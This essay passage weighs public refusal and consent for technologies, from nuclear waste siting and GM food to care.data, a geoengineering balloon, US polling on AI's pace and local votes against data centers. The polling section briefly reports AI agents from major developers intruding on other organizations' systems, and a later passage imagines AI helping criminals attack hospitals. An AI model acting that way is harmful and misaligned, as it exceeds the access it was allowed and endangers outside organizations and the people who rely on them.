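The actual Swiss decision was more complicated than the survey. Wolfenschiessen, the village that the authorities had chosen, backed the project in 1994, when compensation was on offer. Voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden then blocked it, in 1995 and again in 2002. Nidwalden's refusal held, but the Swiss parliament responded with a law that took away the cantons' veto over later projects.

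### People without a vote

Critics of consent-based siting say that volunteers are often too economically dependent to refuse. Eurajoki and Östhammar both have nuclear plants, and the remaining British candidates are next to Sellafield, while Storuman and Malå, which said no, had no nuclear industry. People who have worked in the industry may also understand the risks better than most, so when the same employer provides both the knowledge and the jobs, it is hard to tell informed agreement from dependence.

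Ignace had no nuclear industry either, but it had lost its mines and much of its population. A town in that position has the right to refuse but is less free to use it. Barring poor towns from volunteering would be worse, though, because it would leave them with fewer choices without giving them any more money. The Swedish arrangement is a better answer, since a municipality that could count on investment either way had less reason to accept a repository it didn't want.

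Neighbors complain that they were left out of the decision. The Canadian site is about 40 km from Ignace, and most of the waste would travel more than 1,000 km to get there, past many towns that had no vote. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is on its traditional territory, went to court because the organization had not treated it as a host. Giving every community along the route a veto would make approval almost impossible, because a single refusal would stop the project even if most communities were willing. But someone has to decide which communities get a veto, and the organization that wants the repository has an interest in that decision.

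No siting process can get consent from the people who will live above the waste in the year 5000. Even the last Finnish canisters are due to go underground in the 2120s, when everyone who voted in 2000 will be dead. Supporters of burial reply that leaving the waste at the surface also imposes a choice on later generations, who would have to guard it and pay for its upkeep. That is a strong reason to bury the waste somewhere, but it doesn't help in choosing between Ignace and South Bruce.

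### Why the waste can wait

A siting process can take 20 years because spent fuel is fairly easy to store in the meantime. It is solid and takes up little space. Operators cool it in pools of water for several years and can then move it into steel and concrete casks, which need guards and inspections but no power supply. After about 40 years, its heat and radioactivity have fallen to roughly a thousandth of their level when it left the reactor, so it becomes easier to handle. A council that asks for another two years of drilling therefore does little harm, whereas a frontier AI model may be out of date well before a two-year delay ends.

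Delay has still been expensive for the American government, which promised to start collecting spent fuel from power companies in 1998 and has paid them more than $10 billion in damages for failing to do so. Joule Post puts the American stockpile at about 95,000 metric tons. Most of it sits beside the reactors that produced it, in places that agreed to host a power station but were never asked to store its waste indefinitely. When another community refuses a repository, these places keep the waste by default.

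Interim storage is also why refusing repositories has done little to slow nuclear power. Reactors can keep running for decades with nowhere to bury their fuel. California is an exception, because a 1976 law bars new nuclear plants there until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of the waste. Elsewhere, waste siting at its best meets the first three conditions of meaningful consent, but it gives people a say only over the repository, not over nuclear power itself.

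### Austria votes on a finished reactor

Austrians got a say over the technology itself, but only after the country had finished building its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. On November 5, 1978, after a two-year public debate, the government held a binding national referendum on the law allowing the plant to start operating. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million.

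Some of those votes were not about nuclear safety. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed on and won a larger majority the next year.

Zwentendorf has never produced any nuclear electricity, although such a narrow result could easily have been reversed and supporters of the plant tried for years to reopen the question. In December 1978 parliament banned nuclear power stations unless voters approved them in another referendum. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 turned opinion firmly against nuclear power, and in 1999 Austria wrote the ban into its constitution.

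This refusal met the fourth condition within Austria because it stopped the technology throughout the country instead of moving it to another site. Outside Austria it changed much less. Austria built a coal-fired power station near Zwentendorf to help replace the lost electricity, and it imports power from neighbors that have reactors. In 2000 the Czech Republic started the Temelín nuclear plant near the Austrian border, while Austrian protesters blocked the crossings.

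## Has public refusal slowed a technology that has no site?

Opponents of mines, gas wells and Austria's finished reactor had a physical site where they could protest. An AI model has no such site, so it is more like technologies that reach people through shops, databases or the air. In Europe, shoppers and supermarkets rejected genetically modified food. In England, doctors and patients resisted a plan to pool medical records, and in Sweden an Indigenous council objected to a balloon flight. Each of these refusals stopped something, but only the rejection of genetically modified food clearly slowed a technology, and mostly in Europe.

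### The supermarkets give way

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering its genes directly, for example by adding a bacterial gene that lets maize produce its own insecticide. In 1996 the company Zeneca launched a GM tomato paste in Britain in cans labeled "genetically altered", and it outsold its competitors that summer, according to Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (2018). Sainsbury's and Safeway stocked it beside ordinary paste, so shoppers could choose between them, and its price was about 18% lower by weight, Vivian Moses of King's College London recalled in The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*.

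Shoppers had no such choice with soya, because American exporters shipped GM and ordinary beans mixed together and the soya ended up in all kinds of groceries. The mad cow disease crisis of 1996 had also damaged trust in official assurances about food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 53% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, according to the Eurobarometer surveys that Mohorčich cites.

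Protesters put pressure on the supermarkets, which risked being blamed for whatever was in the food they sold under their own names. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry*, argue that the growth of own-brand food made retailers more responsive to consumers' worries. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, banned GM soya in March 1998. Government officials told the company that it wouldn't be able to find non-GM crops, according to FWi's *Iceland non-GM stance anti-British*.

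FWi's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999) reported that in March 1999 Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer promised to remove GM ingredients from their own brands, and joined retailers from France, Belgium, Switzerland, Italy and Ireland in a consortium to buy non-GM supplies. Tesco, Britain's biggest chain, had modified soya and maize in more than 150 of its own products. Hours after a cabinet minister defended GM food, Tesco announced that it would remove these ingredients, according to The Independent. Most non-GM products cost no more, so shoppers could refuse GM food without giving anything up.

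The supermarket chains' decisions then affected farmers. German retailers indicated they wouldn't buy GM maize from France, and some farmers outside the EU avoided GM seed for fear of losing European customers. The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro described supermarkets as "both very powerful and very vulnerable". They were few enough to dictate terms to suppliers, but competed so hard on quality that none wanted to be the last to sell GM food. The United States had a similar protest movement, but its food processors were more concentrated than its retailers. Schurman and Munro concluded in *Targeting capital* (2009) that the British movement effectively closed the market for GM food, while the American one had a negligible impact.

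It is less certain that the public as a whole had refused. Moses recalled that Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry its customers demanded the change, but when the lords asked how many, the answer was a rather small percentage. A later study in ten European countries compared what shoppers bought with what they told researchers, and nearly half of those who bought food with a GM label had said they wouldn't, according to ISAAA's *Do European Consumers Buy GM Foods?*. ISAAA promotes GM crops, and Moses, who coordinated the study, has little patience with the protesters. But with wind power, too, a determined minority outweighed people with milder views. The supermarkets also risked little by siding with the objectors, because customers who actively wanted GM food were even rarer.

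Refusal was weakest where shoppers couldn't tell that GM crops had been used. Several chains had also promised not to sell pork or poultry from animals raised on GM feed, but this meat carried no GM label. Asda dropped its promise for eggs and poultry in 2010, and by 2013 every large British chain except Waitrose had done the same for pigs and poultry. Moses noticed no reaction from consumers.

### Governments stop approving GM crops

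A company that wanted to sell a new GM crop in the EU needed an approval that involved all the member states, and any of them could raise scientific questions. Environmental groups supplied sympathetic governments with papers and experts. Mohorčich writes that requests for more information had halted the system by 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The halt lasted until 2004.

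The EU never formally adopted a moratorium, and it told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that none existed. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export GM crops, had complained to the WTO in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that a general moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delays", according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

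The panel imposed no sanctions, and four years after its ruling GM food was still hard to find in the EU, as Lieberman and Zito noted in *Contested frames*. Refusal by shoppers and retailers was harder to overrule than refusal by a town, because Texas could pass a law taking away Denton's power to ban fracking, but a trade panel could not make Tesco stock a product.

### Britain holds a debate

In the summer of 2003, Britain's government also asked people directly by sponsoring a national debate called "GM Nation?", with public meetings and a questionnaire. It promised to take the public's views into account when it decided whether to allow commercial GM crops. More than 36,000 people returned the questionnaire, and their answers were overwhelmingly against GM.

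Anyone could take part, so the debate mostly attracted people who already cared. Suppose 40% of a country's people oppose GM crops, the other 60% don't mind them, and opponents are ten times as likely to fill in a form. Opponents would then return 87% of the forms. The organizers had anticipated this problem, so for comparison they ran ten small discussion groups, most of whose members weren't already involved in the issue. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), independent evaluators with behind-the-scenes access concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling, though they didn't find that the public was in favor of GM crops.

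In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), a committee of MPs blamed the government for providing too little money and setting "an absurdly tight deadline". The official reviews of the science and economics, and the results of farm trials, came out too late to inform the discussion. Judged by the four conditions, the government asked people before it made its decision, but it didn't properly inform them and never offered them a veto.

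In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize anyway, with conditions. Bayer, the company behind it, withdrew the maize within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The maize would also have had trouble finding buyers. That January, no British supermarket was using GM ingredients in its own-brand food, and a growing number were asking for GM-free animal feed, according to FoodNavigator's *UK supermarkets to stay GM-free* (2004). The supermarkets had probably done more than the 36,000 questionnaires to keep GM crops out of British fields.

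### Europe stops and the world carries on

From 2015, each EU country could ban its farmers from growing an EU-approved GM crop without having to show that the crop was dangerous. More than half did so. The bans covered only cultivation, so a country could forbid the planting of GM maize while importing GM soya for pig feed.

By the late 2010s, EU farmers could legally grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize. Spain planted roughly 100,000 hectares of it, or about one in every 2,000 hectares of GM crops worldwide. The global area nearly tripled while EU approvals were on hold, from 27.8 million hectares in 1998 to 81.0 million in 2004, according to *Pocket K No. 16* (2020), an ISAAA fact sheet. It reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*.

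The global area of GM crops might have grown even faster if Europe had accepted them. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro describe how some of the world's largest firms reduced their investment in agriculture in the late 1990s, concentrated on a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions. The United States argued at the WTO that the European halt had led some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research, though it had an obvious interest in making that argument.

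The refusal seems to have had more effect on which crops companies developed than on the total area planted with GM crops. Soybean, maize, cotton and canola still dominated GM farming in 2024, and much of that harvest becomes animal feed, oil or cloth. In the United States, farmers gave up GM potatoes after restaurant and catering chains worried about campaigns against their french fries. A few cautious buyers could stop a crop that people would recognize on their plates, even in a country that accepted other GM crops.

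The EU is now relaxing its rules for some gene-edited plants. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's existing DNA, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM rules applied to these plants too. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on a new law in December 2025, and the European Parliament gave final approval on June 17, 2026. The law exempts plants from the GM rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Crops that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides don't qualify. More heavily modified plants will still need approval and labels, and countries can still ban farmers from growing them.

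According to European Commission guidance, the new rules apply from July 2028, ten years after the court's decision. Exempt plants will be labelled on the seed bag but not on the food. Farmers will know what they are planting, but shoppers will no longer be able to tell which food to avoid, unless they buy organic food, which can't use these plants. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused lawmakers of abolishing consumers' minimum rights. Supporters can reply that nobody labels conventionally bred wheat either. But shoppers will lose the kind of information that made the earlier refusal possible, and no government has asked them to agree to that.

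### England's patients and care.data

In 2013 the National Health Service (NHS) in England announced a program called care.data, which would collect records from family doctors every month and link them with other health data in a central database. Its aims included better care and medical research. A 2012 law gave the program all the legal authority it needed by empowering a national agency to collect the records. Doctors had to hand them over unless a patient opted out.

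The public information campaign went badly. NHS England sent a leaflet to households instead of writing to each patient, and it looked rather like junk mail. The leaflet explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, included no opt-out form, and named care.data only to direct readers to a website. Within weeks, patients and doctors were so worried that in February 2014 the NHS suspended the program for six months.

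Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, argue that care.data ran into so much trouble, despite being lawful, partly because it offered few signs that the researchers were trustworthy. They don't blame the details missing from the leaflet, because people who join medical studies rely on such signs and rarely study the paperwork. The program also changed what people expected of their family doctors, who had always kept their records private. One of its stated aims was to drive economic growth, so patients had reason to wonder whether companies would profit from information they had shared in confidence.

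A patient who had never opened the leaflet would have counted as willing, though such a patient had at most acquiesced. Carter and colleagues contrast this with Scotland, where researchers worked within existing law, consulted the public and matched safeguards to the risk of each project. Shah concludes that skipping public engagement to save time is "a false economy". The comparison with Scotland offers some support for this, although Scotland was also attempting something less sweeping.

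NHS England closed care.data in 2016, which delayed a single national database much more than it delayed research on patient records. That research had been growing for more than two decades, and *Opting out of care.data* names five other databases that academics and government were already using. The NHS tried a similar plan in 2021 and had to postpone it after another wave of opt-outs.

Patients could opt out of the program, and if they stopped trusting their doctors they could also withhold their symptoms, which would damage both their care and the data. The program also depended on one public body, NHS England. No competitor would collect the same records if it stopped, and its ministers had to face voters.

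### Harvard's balloon over Sweden

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with tiny particles in the stratosphere. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a plan to release a small quantity of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 over Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested only the equipment.

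The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Saami people, objected in a letter that February. According to The Harvard Crimson, the council said that there were no acceptable reasons to carry out the experiment in Sweden or anywhere else, and that it posed "a real moral hazard", meaning that the promise of a technical fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, suspended the flight. Harvard's advisory committee then postponed it to hear Swedish and Indigenous views.

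The Saami Council was objecting to a technology that could eventually change the climate for everyone. It had little reason to fear the flight itself, but the launch was the point at which it could intervene. David Keith, one of the project's leaders, said the Harvard team was considering moving the test to the United States, but it never flew there either, and the team canceled the experiment in March 2024. The objection wasn't the only cause. Keith had left for another university in 2023, and his colleague Frank Keutsch said he wanted to pursue other research.

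Stopping SCoPEx doesn't seem to have slowed the field. When it ended, Keutsch told E&E, in an article carried by Scientific American, that the field had changed greatly in the past few years and that its community was expanding. As the departing project leader, he might have wanted to sound positive, but later events support him. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. An American startup, Make Sunsets, had already released sulfur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022 without consulting anyone. The Saami Council's objection worked because Harvard had set up a committee to listen to objections. A less scrupulous group might have launched the balloon anyway, so this kind of refusal can hold back the most careful researchers while others continue.

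### Does AI have the same weak points?

What gave refusal its force differed between the three cases, and frontier AI shares only some of these features.

| | GM food in Europe | care.data | SCoPEx | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people identify it and decline? | Yes, when food had a label | Yes, if they knew they could opt out | No individual could opt out | Often for chatbots, rarely for AI inside other services |
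| Whose cooperation did it need? | A few supermarket chains | NHS England and family doctors | A launch company and Harvard | Cloud providers and large customers, but no retailer |
| What could replace it? | Non-GM ingredients, mostly at no extra cost | Existing research databases | Other research on geoengineering | Older models or human work, often at a cost |

People can recognize a chatbot and close it, but they usually can't tell whether a model helped reject their job application or insurance claim, just as someone eating chicken usually can't tell whether it was raised on GM feed. Labels would help somewhat, but an applicant who learns that an employer uses AI may still need the job.

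AI has bottlenecks too, but they are less useful to objectors than the supermarkets were. A developer doesn't need shops, because it can sell a model directly to anyone with a web browser. It does need cloud computing, but the main cloud companies have invested heavily in AI developers: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Sainsbury's had no comparable stake in GM soya. The closest equivalents to the supermarkets are probably large customers such as banks, hospitals and school systems, which choose AI tools for many people and have their own reputations to protect. If enough of them refused a new model until it met certain conditions, its developer would have to take those conditions seriously.

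AI developers might still hold out longer than seed companies did. *Go Mobilize*, an Effective Altruism Forum post comparing GM protests with campaigns to pause AI, argues that AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotech firms did. It adds that public pressure has sometimes changed large technology companies' decisions. An AI company whose investors expect enormous profits later can survive losing some customers now, whereas sellers of GM soya needed buyers every harvest.

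The biggest difference between GM food and AI may be the availability of substitutes. A biscuit maker could switch to ordinary soya and sell the same biscuits at the same price. Somebody who objects to the pace of AI gains nothing by switching from one company's newest model to another's, and would have to keep using an older one or do without. Last year's model is good enough for writing a letter, but developers eventually withdraw old models, and a software firm that refuses better tools may lose contracts to a rival that accepts them. European supermarkets avoided that problem by rejecting GM food at almost the same time, so none had to compete with a chain that was profiting from it.

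## What do people say about the pace of AI, and does using it count as consent?

Many Americans who dislike the pace of AI use it anyway, whereas European shoppers who disliked GM food could buy something else. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that most adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, while roughly one in four used a chatbot every day. Opponents of AI's pace can cite the first finding as evidence of public support, and developers can cite the second.

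### Five polls, five questions

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls. Depending on the poll, 55% to 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

| Pollster | What it asked | Sample and dates (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Should US AI companies "stop" or "slow down" developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 1,202 adults, September 24–27 | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
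| The Economist/YouGov | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 1,381 registered voters, October 2–5 | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |
| AP-NORC | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast", "not developing fast enough", or about right? | 2,140 adults, September 24–28 | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Fox News | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 1,005 registered voters, January 23–26 | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
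| CBS News/YouGov | What should US AI companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 2,051 adults, September 16–18 | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |

With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of about four points between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls. The actual difference is 22 points, and most of it probably comes from differences in their questions.

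Someone can think AI is advancing too quickly without wanting it slowed down. A man whose son has a rare disease, for example, might find the speed of AI frightening and still not want anyone to delay the research. YouGov asked about both views in separate polls. In its poll for the Economist, 71% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in its poll for CBS, 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop. One poll covered registered voters and the other all adults, so the 16-point gap is only a rough measure of the difference between the two views.

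Quinnipiac also asked about a policy, but its wording gave people a reason to slow down and a point at which companies could speed up again, which seems to have made even stopping more attractive. "Stop" was chosen by 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents and 12% of CBS's, presumably because stopping until someone has checked the safety sounds temporary. Some of the difference may also be because Quinnipiac asked only about "powerful" systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

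Advocacy groups' polls also find high support when the questions include similar conditions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate support because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement.

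Researchers can correct for this by also including a statement that takes the opposite view. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people to rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7. Two supported slowing AI down, and the third opposed government regulation that would do so. The researchers reverse the third answer, so that a 6 becomes a 2. Someone who agrees with everything and answers 6 each time then averages about 4.7 instead of 6, which is close to the middle of the scale.

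Pollsters also have to decide how to handle people who have no opinion. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds, so Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer. When Pew asked about pace in February, 16% chose "not sure" and 19% said the pace was about right, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's results include almost nobody without an opinion, and 27% said "about right". The polls were seven months apart, but some of that 27% may have had no view. If so, a pollster who reported all of them as content with the pace would be counting people with no view as approving.

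The share of people who want AI to go faster hardly depends on how the question is worded. It was between 1% and 8% in all five polls, and 2% in Pew's.

### The parties move apart

The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so the level of concern is a poor guide to how fast the technology is advancing. Gallup (2026) asked different questions and found that attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

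Opinion about pace looks similarly steady. In May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to YouGov (2026), and the same share of registered voters thought so in October. Between the two polls, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace.

But the total does not show the growing division between the parties. In YouGov's poll of late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82% and 59%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 23. President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown in September, and Democrats had made his resistance to regulation a campaign issue. Some people were probably following their party's leaders, and might change their answers again if those leaders changed their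 positions.

Most Republicans object to the pace of AI in some polls but not in others, depending on the question. In the three polls that asked people to judge the pace and published results by party, 54% to 59% of Republicans called it too fast. In a CBS poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 68% of Democrats.

### Other countries are more cheerful

A poll of Americans covers only one of the countries AI affects, though many of the leading developers are based there. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup also found high levels of worry in Britain, Canada, the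 Netherlands and a few other Western countries, but was not sure why.

Several pollsters have found the same result in America. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative than positive views in all of them. He left out polls from opt-in online panels because these can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew's randomly recruited panel put the figure at 3%. YouGov also uses opt-in panels, but its two polls produced the second-highest and lowest figures in the table, so the choice of panel can't explain the range.

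When a survey offers a middle option, its results can make a country look either ambivalent or hostile to AI. Most Americans in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* described AI's effect on society today as mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. In Britain, King's College London found that 41% of people were afraid of AI. 24% thought it was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed, according to figures Shah cites.

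None of these international questions was about pace. A shopkeeper in Nairobi who feels hopeful about AI might still want a few years to get used to each new model, or might want better models sooner. Combining such answers into a world verdict would also require a rule about whose answers count.

### What people would give up

People who think AI is moving too fast may not care very much about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll that asked how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But respondents could call every goal important, so these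 ratings don't show what they would give up.

Pollsters learn more when they make people pick a single top issue. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 28% of likely voters chose threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare. That left 16% for everything else, including AI. A voter who fears losing her job to AI might have answered "the economy", so the figure somewhat understates interest in AI.

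Unlike with wind power, the majority with mild views on AI wants caution, and the companies building the models have far more at stake than most poll respondents. A politician could ignore 64% of the public on an issue that affects how few of them vote.

Voters also disagree about who should act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) described a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to regulate AI, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. People agree more about testing. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests before release.

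The downside of slower AI development that American politicians mention most often is losing to China. The Fox poll asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development. This result is not decisive, because the careful option sounded prudent and the question stated no downside to it.

In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled by the firm Change Research preferred stricter AI regulation even if it meant potentially giving up the American lead, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans favored the stricter rules than opposed them. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, although most voters then also wanted to maintain the lead.

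This is good evidence that people still support regulation when China is mentioned. It is weaker evidence about pace, because a country can have strict rules and fast progress. Giving up a US lead in AI may also have seemed a small sacrifice, because few Americans thought the country had one. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June, 36% of Americans thought China was already more advanced in AI, while only 12% thought the United States was. Only 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead.

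To measure how many people change their minds because of China, a pollster could mention the trade-off to only a randomly chosen half of the sample. The Australian researchers did this with the jobs at their imaginary mine. Other downsides of a delay are worth testing too, such as a later cure for a disease. The answers would still be hypothetical, because respondents would not have lived through the delay they accepted.

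### A billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and a developer could argue that this is better evidence of what the public wants than any poll. Using a chatbot takes time and sometimes money, and anyone who regrets it can stop, whereas telling an interviewer that AI is moving too fast takes no sacrifice. Economists call preferences shown through choices "revealed preferences" and often trust them more than stated ones. Some European shoppers, for example, bought GM food after saying they wouldn't.

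People have also kept adopting AI while hearing about its dangers. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who used it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Using AI also has some effect on its pace, since subscriptions help pay for the next model. If most customers canceled, developers would have less money and less reason to hurry. So using AI is a better candidate for consent than living contentedly beside a wind farm that somebody else decided to build.

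But many users don't think they are endorsing AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans in February and March what effect AI would have on the country. Among heavy users, 34% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Light users were more pessimistic (47% negative, 15% positive). In most of the countries that Gallup surveyed, people who used AI more also trusted it more, but the researchers couldn't tell which led to the other.

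Users can also consent only for themselves. A landlady who has a chatbot write her advertisements has accepted it, but she can't do so for the copywriter she used to pay. As of March 2026, 27% of Americans had never used AI tools (Quinnipiac University, 2026), yet they live with AI's effects on jobs, schools and elections just as users do.

Her agreement doesn't cover the next model either. She may be happy with the current one and hope it stays the same for five years, but no developer offers a cheaper subscription in exchange for slower progress, and her monthly payment helps fund whatever the company builds next.

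Other people never chose to use AI. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% over the same months of 2025. Some of those workers asked for an AI tool, while others found one in their email program after a software update or had a manager who required it. Treating use as consent counts all of them as willing, much as care.data would have counted patients who never opened the leaflet.

Even people who are free to refuse AI have little reason to do so individually. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant is worth $500 a year to each of a billion users, and that its rapid development exposes each of them to risks they would pay $2,000 a year to avoid. If they all stopped using it, each would be $1,500 better off. If only one woman stops, and the risk falls in proportion to the number of users, she loses $500 and reduces her own risk by an amount worth $2,000 divided by a billion, or two ten-thousandths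 of a cent. It would therefore be sensible for her to keep using the assistant and also vote for a slowdown.

So there is no contradiction in the polls. The woman is considering what everyone should do when a pollster asks whether companies should slow down, but she is deciding only for herself when she opens the assistant. A developer who cites her use as proof that she accepts the pace is treating that personal choice as her view of what everyone should do. If she valued the assistant at $3,000, however, she would also have good reason to oppose the slowdown.

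### Locke's traveler and Hume's sleeping passenger

Philosophers have long argued about whether people can consent without saying so. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke used tacit consent, which people give through their actions, to explain why those who had never expressly agreed to a government should obey it. He held that anyone who benefits from a government's territory, even by just traveling on a road there, agrees to obey its laws for as long as the benefit lasts.

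A chatbot user is like Locke's traveler. He enjoys the service, so it is reasonable to hold him to its terms, and he can leave by closing the page. But for Locke, tacit consent obliges the traveler to obey only while he is in the country, and only an express promise makes him a permanent member of it. By the same reasoning, the user has agreed to follow the company's rules while he uses its product, but it would be a stretch to say he has also authorized the company to release a more powerful model later.

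David Hume attacked the idea of tacit consent in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume said we might as well claim that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep freely accepts the captain's authority by staying, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

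Hume's reply is strongest where leaving is hard. A student who makes birthday cards with an image generator could easily stop, so his use does show that he accepts that product. A call center worker whose employer monitors her with AI would have to quit and lose her wages to avoid it. Nobody can opt out of risks that everyone shares, such as an AI system that helps criminals attack hospitals, because even someone who deletes every AI app still needs the hospital.

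Hume thought people should obey their governments whether or not they had consented, because society couldn't survive otherwise. A developer could similarly defend the pace of AI without appealing to consent, by pointing to the medicines or discoveries that a delay would postpone. The billion users would be useful evidence for that argument, since people rarely keep using something that doesn't benefit them.

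## Does refusing data centers slow AI?

Many Americans can now vote on the data centers that will run the next AI model, though chatbot users get no vote on the model itself. Residents can make delay expensive for a data center's developer, as opponents of mines did for mining companies. In 2026, residents stopped or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars every quarter. This slows AI only if the computers aren't installed elsewhere, and only to the extent that AI progress depends on having more of them.

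### Forty-one local votes

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data center measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

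Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four Ohio communities banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, while others, including Piqua, banned data centers outright. Piqua's residents also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a Meta data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. One Wisconsin community will now hold a vote on any development costing more than $450 million, so its residents can reject each one.

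Councils had been acting for months before the election. They and other authorities passed 173 moratoria on new data centers in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

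State governments were slower. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. On July 14, New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause, which covers projects needing more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). A stricter bill was on its way to her desk in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

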